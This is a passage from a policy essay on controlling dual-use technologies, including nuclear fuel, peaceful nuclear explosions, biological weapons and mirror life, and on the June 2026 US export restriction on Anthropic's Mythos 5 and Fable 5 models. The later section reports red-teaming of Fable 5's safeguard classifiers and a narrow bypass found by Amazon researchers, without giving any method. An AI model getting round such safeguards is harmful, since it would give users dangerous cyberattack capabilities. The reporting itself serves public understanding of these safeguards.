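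Recent American experience also suggests that cost is the main obstacle. *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Nikitin, Andrews and Holt, 2010) reported that after "several decades of widespread stagnation" companies had announced licence applications for 30 new American reactors. Only two of them opened, at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate, although Congress had simplified licensing in the meantime. Cheap natural gas had made most of the others unattractive. A new attempt began in October 2026, when the US government outlined a $120 billion framework with South Korea for eight large reactors in the United States, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026). South Korea runs 26 reactors at home and exports others, so its long wait for enrichment rights has not stopped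 it from building a large reactor industry.

### Three accidents

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The plant released little radiation, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then tightened its rules. Utilities with half-built reactors faced further delays at a time when interest rates were near their peak.

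The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 had a greater effect in Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. All 54 of Japan's reactors had stopped by May 2012, and only some have restarted.

These accidents turned voters and governments against nuclear reactors, even though nobody had misused them. The accidents cannot explain the decline in American orders before 1979, but they help explain why so few Western countries resumed building when interest rates fell.

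### Germany's three-month moratorium

On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended for three months a law that would have let Germany's reactors run longer. The next day the government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for the same period. None of them restarted, nor did an eighth that was already out of service. At the end of June parliament voted to close all eight for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three stayed open until April 2023 because Germany had lost its supply of Russian gas.

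The three months were meant for a safety review. Germany's reactor safety commission found the plants fairly robust, but a separate ethics commission advised leaving nuclear power within a decade, and the government took that advice. Courts later ruled that the order closing two of the reactors had been unlawful, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out.

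Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power before its moratorium after Fukushima, so its case is limited evidence that a temporary pause on AI would become permanent. A 2002 law had limited how long reactors could run, and Merkel's government had extended those limits only months before Fukushima, against strong opposition. In late March 2011 her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost six decades, to a coalition led by the Greens. The moratorium let her government return to a policy that many voters already preferred. Without that history, the pause might have ended on schedule.

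### How far fear of misuse slowed nuclear power

Fear of misuse slowed nuclear power in India. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation after India's 1974 nuclear test, and other suppliers also withdrew. Indian engineers had to develop their own versions of the Canadian power reactor with limited supplies of uranium. Decades later, nuclear power still provided only about 3% of the country's electricity.

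Elsewhere the effect was smaller and less direct. American utilities had built small storage pools because they expected to send their spent fuel away for reprocessing. When the reprocessing plants did not open, the fuel stayed at the power stations and gave opponents of nuclear power a strong argument about waste. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste permanently. Carter also opposed the country's main breeder reactor project, but Congress kept it going until 1983, then cancelled it mostly because of its cost.

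Outside India, then, controls against misuse limited what countries could do with nuclear fuel, while money, weak demand and fear of accidents limited how many reactors they built. This supports the claim that targeted controls can leave a technology free to grow. But nuclear power stagnated, so it is a poor example of a technology that flourished under control, and it would be wrong to blame safeguards for the stagnation.

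### The five questions applied to nuclear fuel technology

Officials mainly feared that governments would buy civil plants and use them to make bombs. State Department advisers also warned in 1974 that non-state groups might one day threaten the United States with nuclear violence, which was a reason to keep separated plutonium out of ordinary trade.

Suppliers restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants much more tightly than sales of reactors. The United States halted commercial reprocessing at home for about four years and kept a veto over what many customers did with their fuel.

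Restricting supply worked well in the 1970s because only a few countries could supply these plants, but it has become less effective since. Centrifuge designs leaked, and a centrifuge plant is small enough to hide. A supplier can also decide that a customer matters more than the restriction, as the Saudi agreement shows.

Few people with influence needed reprocessing, because American companies had lost money on it and utilities could buy fresh uranium instead. France, Britain and Japan had invested more heavily and refused to stop. Reactors had much stronger support, so governments never seriously considered banning their export.

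Pakistan built nuclear weapons even though it never received the French reprocessing plant. South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil did not build them, and refusing these countries reprocessing plants probably helped, although American protection gave South Korea and Taiwan another reason not to. The largest identifiable harm was to India's power programme. Countries without the technology also resent the restrictions and see the suppliers as a club that keeps valuable knowledge for itself.

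## Dual-use work that was stopped

People cite bird flu research, commercial encryption and nuclear power as precedents because all three continued under controls. A sample chosen this way cannot show how often control is enough. If governments had controlled ten dual-use technologies, somebody who studied only those ten would find that development continued every time, whether governments had halted ten others or a hundred.

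Halted work is also easy to overlook because it leaves no industry behind. An idea that scientists dropped early may have left almost no record.

A list of halts is a selected sample too, so it cannot give a rate either. It can show whether fear of misuse has ever stopped anything, and under what conditions. One example is the American halt to nuclear fuel reprocessing, which came when the industry was already losing money. The others range from the use of nuclear bombs for engineering, which the United States and the Soviet Union tried for years, to an organism that nobody has made.

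### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear weapons production and promoted civil nuclear power, set up Project Plowshare to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions. Physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory wanted to use the explosions to dig harbours and canals and to break open rock that held natural gas. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* counts 27 tests between 1961 and 1973, with 35 explosions in total.

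A nuclear explosion near the surface digs a crater by throwing out rock and radioactive material. *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) describes a plan to blast a harbour this way at Cape Thompson, Alaska. Its promoters called the area a wasteland, though the Inupiat village of Point Hope was 48 kilometres away. Biologists traced how fallout would reach the villagers, who ate caribou that fed on contaminated lichen. The US Atomic Energy Commission abandoned the plan in 1962.

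The larger goal was to dig a new canal across Central America with nuclear explosives. Planners estimated that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes, and a 1963 treaty forbade any nuclear explosion that carried radioactive debris across a border. In 1970 a federal study commission advised against basing any canal decision on nuclear digging.

Gas looked more promising, because engineers could bury the bomb deep enough to contain the blast. At Rulison in Colorado in 1969, a 40-kiloton explosion freed as much gas in a month as the region's wells usually gave in six years. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the commission would not let the company sell it. None of the three gas tests earned any money. By 1974 the programme had spent about $82 million on them. According to an estimate in the Department of Energy's history, 25 years of production would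 recover only 15 to 40% of that. Meanwhile, engineers were learning to fracture rock with high-pressure fluid.

Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, argues that gas freed by the blasts would have given consumers less than 1% of the radiation dose they get from natural sources, but that the public would not accept any added radiation. The industry also needed hundreds of blasts to make a difference to national supply, and each would have left a radioactive site. The Department of Energy dates the end of Plowshare to 1975, and Nordyke and Pell date it to 1977. Cost and fallout ended the program, and fear of weapons played little part.

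The Soviet Union went much further, carrying out 122 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988 and testing 13 uses for them. More than half were used to map deep rock with seismic waves or to create salt caverns for storing gas products. Explosions also sealed four runaway gas wells that engineers had failed to close by other means. Nordyke, a former Livermore official, thinks several of the uses were worth their cost. But almost half the salt caverns at two sites failed, radioactive gas escaped at 26 sites, and a test crater for a canal slumped in 1971. Russia has to restrict and monitor more than 100 sites indefinitely.

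The Soviet programme of peaceful nuclear explosions ended because President Gorbachev suspended nuclear weapons tests in 1989.

Diplomats had known since 1958 that peaceful explosions would undermine a ban on weapons tests. A device that digs a canal is a nuclear bomb, and anyone who learns to make a cleaner one has learned something about weapons. According to Nordyke, American weapons scientists considered four ways round the problem:

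- A country could explode any device it liked in front of foreign observers, without instruments to measure performance. But the size of the blast, or microscopic debris, could still tell the designers whether a new idea had worked.
- Each country could put existing devices into an international store on the day the ban began, and use only those.
- Each side could use the other's devices.
- The other nuclear powers could inspect every device. The physicist Edward Teller, Plowshare's best-known advocate, said this was possible but would give away closely guarded information.

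The last three would probably have limited engineers to obsolete bombs, but digging required new ones that produced less fallout. All four were attempts at a targeted control, and Nordyke concluded that nobody had found one that worked.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, partly to win over India, Argentina and Brazil. India stayed out of the treaty but attended IAEA meetings on these explosions, where it expressed interest in using them to mine copper. India's 1974 test convinced many governments that a country could hide a weapons programme by calling it peaceful.

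In 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to suspend peaceful nuclear explosions for as long as a complete test ban lasted. The talks failed over other issues, and Soviet engineers continued the explosions for another decade. When negotiations resumed in 1994, China wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology forever, and that strict approval and monitoring would prevent misuse.

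*Unfinished Business*, a history of the treaty talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, explains why most delegations refused to exempt peaceful nuclear explosions. Campaigners pointed out that if the treaty allowed explosions with no military benefit, weapons laboratories would have a reason to set up teams to design them. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty therefore bans every nuclear explosion. A member may ask for the ban on peaceful explosions to be reconsidered, but lifting it would require all members to agree at a review conference and again at an amendment conference. The World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* notes that the treaty has not yet entered into force, so its ban does not yet bind states.

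Fear of misuse led governments to agree on a total ban on a peaceful technology. But the American programme had ended about twenty years earlier and the Soviet one several years earlier, and the country that objected had never had a programme.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was written solely to prevent misuse. It bans states from holding any biological agent or toxin, whatever its origin, unless they hold it for a peaceful or protective purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than on a fixed list of microbes, it allows medical research and covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972.

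The drawback of banning work by its purpose is that inspectors cannot observe purpose, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. The quantity of bacteria a state holds gives some indication, but bacteria multiply, so a small legal stock can quickly become a large illegal one. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because plutonium does not multiply.

The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it despite being one of the three governments that formally look after the treaty. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. They worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted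 the programme in 1992.

Governments have accepted more verification for chemical weapons than for biological ones. The treaty banning chemical weapons, in force since 1997, lets inspectors make routine visits and investigate alleged violations. Wasil and colleagues record that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the biological convention because it worried about exposing companies' proprietary information. American officials also argued that inspections would miss hidden work, as had happened with Iraq's enrichment programme. But dozens of sites are harder to hide than a few buildings, and inspectors might at least have made hiding them harder.

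The United States gave up little by accepting the ban on biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, when his advisers thought such weapons were unreliable and the country had nuclear weapons to deter attack. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but its leaders continued their biological weapons programme.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes their worries that disease-causing bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or that harmless ones might acquire genes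 that cause cancer. The work needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories, so a leak could reach the neighbours.

Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them researchers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended matching laboratory containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and not doing the most dangerous experiments at all. In June 1976 the NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. The organisers had kept biological warfare off the agenda, so the guidelines covered accidents but not misuse.

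The omission may have seemed reasonable because the Biological Weapons Convention was due to take effect the following month. But Biopreparat had started work at about the same time, and its scientists later used genetic engineering to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which Berg's group had feared somebody might do by accident.

The essay in Issues in Science and Technology disputes the common view in later accounts that Asilomar proved scientists can govern themselves. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, support its case. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on the research. A board of residents then met twice a week through the autumn of 1976, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. The city's ordinance of February 1977 went beyond the federal guidelines by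 requiring a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

The ordinance may not deserve much credit for that, since the universities were there already. But the strict local rules did not drive the industry away. The NIH gradually relaxed its guidelines as the feared accidents did not happen.

The NIH now proposes to replace them. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, sets out a draft policy that would cover all biohazards in laboratory research, including natural microbes that cause human disease, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. The policy would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH money, whoever funds the project. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after the NIH publishes a final version. The draft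 is still mainly about safety, though the NIH also asked how to handle "biosecurity challenges", which include deliberate misuse.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things use only one form of each. Their proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and their DNA contains a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

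Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which are useful in medicine because the body's enzymes fit the normal form and are slow to break down the mirror form. For the same reason, a whole mirror organism might resist everything that normally keeps bacteria in check. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it. It would have trouble digesting much of the food around it, but it might still grow on nutrients that have no handedness.

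In December 2024 a group of scientists, 38 according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, published a warning in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of them had hoped to make such cells themselves. The group called for nobody to create a mirror organism without strong new evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts. They did not ask chemists to stop making mirror molecules.

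Their warning covered both accidents and misuse. An accidental release would have the same result as a deliberate one, because no one could control the organism afterwards. Mirror bacteria would therefore be a poor weapon for any government that wants its own population to survive, though not for someone who does not care about survival.

The idea of preventing mirror life has met little open opposition. Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that "pretty much everyone" agreed. Ireland reported in July 2026 that mirror life was still hypothetical but that preventing it was proving harder than people might expect. The difficulty is deciding where to stop, because a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would let chemists produce mirror drugs cheaply but would also be one of the hardest parts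 of a mirror cell to make. Forbidding only the finished cell would leave researchers free to build nearly all of it, but extending the ban to the ribosome would mean giving up some medicines.

*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that some scientists were pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions on mirror life research. In July 2026, the US government barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The Biological Weapons Convention would already forbid making one as a weapon, but not making one out of curiosity. In October, the Russian newspaper Kommersant was still reporting scientists' appeals not to create mirror bacteria.

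### What made stopping possible

Countries agreed to the weapons convention and the treaty ban on peaceful nuclear explosions mainly because they feared misuse. Each banned either weapons or something that could not be told apart from them. Plowshare ended because of its cost and fallout. Scientists paused recombinant DNA work because they feared accidents, and mirror life raises fears of both accidents and misuse. None of these halts closed a profitable civilian industry.

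Where halts lasted, people also had a good alternative. Gas companies could fracture rock without nuclear explosives, and countries with nuclear weapons did not need biological weapons to deter an attack. Chemists can make mirror molecules one at a time, without creating mirror bacteria. Recombinant DNA had no such substitute, since no other method could put a human gene into a bacterium and make it produce insulin. Biologists accepted a pause of about two years, then resumed work under rules.

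Stopping this work was easier because few people had to agree. Only two countries ran large programmes of peaceful nuclear explosions. Berg's letter went to a small field whose leading researchers knew one another, and few laboratories today have the skills to try to build a mirror cell.

The Soviet Union is an exception to this pattern in two cases. It gave up peaceful nuclear explosions, which had found real industrial uses, because it cared more about a halt to weapons tests. A state can therefore sacrifice something useful for a larger bargain. With biological weapons, the Soviet Union continued work that the pattern suggests it would have stopped. Few states had large programmes, American officials thought the weapons had little value, and nuclear weapons were a substitute, yet Soviet leaders secretly expanded their programme after signing the ban. Outsiders had misjudged how much Soviet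 leaders wanted the weapons, and nobody had the power to inspect.

Mirror life fits the pattern best but is also the least tested of these cases. Scientists agreed to stop while a mirror cell was probably at least a decade away and nobody was making money from the work. The agreement will be harder to keep if drug companies come to depend on mirror ribosomes and the remaining steps become easy.

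## The 2026 US export restriction on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models that people were already using, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first large case of a government restricting a released AI model for fear of misuse. Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use them, because officials feared that the models would help people attack computer systems. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

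### One model, two products

A tool that finds security flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding such flaws. The company gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a selected group of companies and agencies that used the model to repair their own systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

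In June Anthropic released the same underlying model to a small number of Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, and to the public as Fable 5, with much stronger ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

The main safeguards on Fable 5 were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to allow only requests that looked clearly safe, which meant blocking many harmless ones too. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected that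 somebody eventually would, and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts.

The safeguards mattered so much because a member of the public who got past all of them would, in effect, have had Mythos 5.

### The executive order of 2 June

At the start of his second term, President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, including a program for the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety test results. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* compares that decision with the events of June 2026, when the administration was looking for similar information.

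Its new approach was voluntary. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, officials were to create a framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Chatham House reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access and that lobbying shortened the period.

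The 2 June order stated that nothing in that section authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the directive that followed ten days later a stark contradiction of this promise. Read strictly, the clause only stops officials from using that section to require licences, and the Commerce Department relied on older laws. But a company that read the order would hardly have expected the directive.

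### Eighteen days

Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, except permanent residents.

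The letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Reddie, who directs a risk and security laboratory at Berkeley, writes that the complete shutdown may also have had a political purpose. It drew more attention than a ban on foreigners alone would have.

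On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. He had decided that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, so an attached list of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure no longer needed a licence for themselves or their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed one for Mythos 5 either. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so for a few days the more dangerous product was back in use while the version with stronger safeguards was still unavailable. This made some sense, because officials could vet a short list of infrastructure operators but not the whole public.

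The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

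Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) described the promise of early review as a way to avoid another delayed release. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic started drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass, which would score four things:

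- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find or obtain it.

A scale like this would have helped on 12 June, because the government and Anthropic were arguing about the severity of a single bypass and had no agreed way to measure it.

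### What the restriction left alone

The Commerce Department controlled access to two finished models. The table shows how the restriction affected related activities.

| Activity | Position from 12 to 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Foreigners' use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Needed a licence; listed partners' foreign staff exempt for Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Americans' use of the two models | Legal, but impossible until Anthropic restored access |
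| Work on the two models by Anthropic's foreign staff | Needed a licence; exempt for Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Anthropic's older models | Unrestricted |
| Training new models | Unrestricted |
| Rival companies' models | Unrestricted by the letter |

The restriction affected research only through Anthropic's foreign staff. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at American laboratories from their employers' best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. This overstates the effect, since the rule did not cover the many people born abroad who have become citizens or permanent residents. Even so, the letter may have denied access to the model to some of the people who could have repaired its safeguards.

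According to Chatham House's commentary, blocking a model around the time of its release does not slow frontier development. The developer has already trained the model and keeps the knowledge and computers that produced it.

### Using a model as an export

A government normally controls exports by stopping items at the border or stopping people from sending them abroad. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, however, stayed on Anthropic's servers. Customers sent questions to those servers and received answers, but never the models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy.

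The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but a letter covering every foreign national in the world had no precedent.

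The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about such services. But although the order was meant to keep the models from those services, it also applied to people with no link to them, such as a programmer in Canada.

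Lawyers found the treatment of remote access just as novel. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as an export to that person's country. In the 1990s this doctrine could cover teaching encryption to foreign students. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software on somebody else's server, without receiving its source code or underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

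The government had possible answers, and lawyers disagreed about how good they were:

- Treat access as a slow leak of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expected the department to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay replies that a skilled person can also work back from a finished program to its source code, and the rules still do not count giving a foreign national in the United States the finished program as an export.
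- Treat dangerous answers as the export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the rules define technology broadly enough that instructions for building a cyberattack tool might qualify. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.
- Control the weights. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law best. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would have reached only employees.

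Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain". According to both, a narrower action would have been easier to defend than the one the department took.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It had lost access to Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. The company argued that no existing export classification covered AI models hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As in the Dutch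 H5N1 case and the American encryption cases, the litigation ended before any court had made a final ruling on the main question, so officials could try the same legal theory again.

### Was the danger real?

The government never published its evidence, and the letter gave no details of the concern. The fullest account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. In his account, as Rozenshtein reports it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic refused, so the government used export control as a last resort. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

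Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models on the same tasks, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The company warned that withdrawing every model with a weakness of this size would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

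Anthropic was judging its own product, and its tests addressed only the behaviour in the Amazon report, so they could not rule out that someone would soon find a wider bypass. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, it was not absurd for an official to treat one gap in the safeguards as a sign of others. But thousands of hours of testing had failed to find a universal bypass, which is better evidence about the safeguards as a whole than one narrow failure. The dispute may have ended because the government got the repair it had asked for all along, or because it learned that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

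Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the June order. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. Officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. But two weeks later they asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, which suggests they were worried about the technology as well as the company.

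Security specialists were divided. Amazon's researchers had raised the alarm, but an independent reviewer cited in Legion's lawsuit called the government's response "way out of line". Reddie argued that nobody can build a useful model that is impossible to misuse, so a regulator who demands one may end up with no useful models. He favours layered protections that make misuse harder, such as technical safeguards combined with monitoring and user vetting.

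Defenders abroad also lost a tool for repairing their systems. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it "baffling" that officials would loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China while cutting off close allies. Attackers in those countries lost access as well, but they could still use the weaker models.

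### The people who wanted a law

Anthropic complained on 12 June that the directive followed no transparent process grounded in technical facts, but it did not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted officials to be able to block a model that failed, with protection against political favouritism.

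Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thought the episode proved the need for legislation. He called export control "a blunt trade instrument" with no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order the worst version of a licensing system, because it came after the models' release and followed no agreed test.

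The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually aligned with the Democrats, accepted that a president might need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wanted Congress to attach conditions, including public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Graylin and Rosenwasser cited China in response to the objection that rules slow an industry down. Chinese companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a public AI service, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. China's experience shows that an industry can grow rapidly with review before release, but it is a weaker guide to whether such review is fair, since the Chinese assessments also enforce political censorship.

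Others thought Anthropic had brought the restriction on itself. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, agreed that Anthropic had invited strict controls but objected to the order as political interference in computing. Both objections also apply to a statute, which would make permanent a power these critics do not want the government to have.

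### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said it had done so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government had vetted the recipients. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

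No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market, so "voluntary" overstates how free its choice was. Officials got OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 for about two weeks without using any legal power that a court could review.

The framework called for in the June order was due on 1 August. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished it early that month and declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of the things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress noted that several senators had already written to the administration to ask about the framework. Publishing the classified tests might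 help someone build a model that stays just under the threshold, but that does not explain why officials would keep the procedure secret as well.

When the restriction ended, Anthropic promised to work with the government and rival developers on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and securing frontier models. It also said such rules should become strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer. A voluntary standard would not settle whether the government can treat a foreigner's use of an American model as an export.

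### The comparison with PGP

Critics quickly compared the June order with the encryption controls of the 1990s. In *Because We Can*, the technologist Weeraman (2026) recalls ordering a copy of the OpenBSD operating system to Sri Lanka about 25 years ago. It came with a T-shirt that had an encryption program's source code printed on the back. American law did not cover the program because it came from Germany, but the same code would have been classed as a weapon had it been written in the United States. Weeraman argues that the old controls hurt only American sellers and their foreign customers, because strong encryption was already available elsewhere, and that the government is now using the same kind of control.

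Parts of the comparison hold. Companies in the 1990s often sold the weak export version at home because keeping two versions was expensive. Similarly, Anthropic shut out Americans because it could not separate them from foreign users. Foreign competitors also saw an opportunity. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese laboratory promoted its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

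Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but the models must already have been in training, because training a large model takes more than a day. They also report that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Most of that growth must have come before June, so it is better evidence that foreign customers could turn to these models than that the order caused them to do so.

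The comparison with PGP, the free encryption program, fails because anyone who had PGP could copy it and give it away, and no official could call the copies back. Anthropic, by contrast, ended access to its models everywhere within hours. As Reddie puts it, the technology stays in one place while people all over the world use its abilities. A government with authority over the company that owns the servers can therefore enforce a restriction on a hosted model far more completely than it could on PGP.

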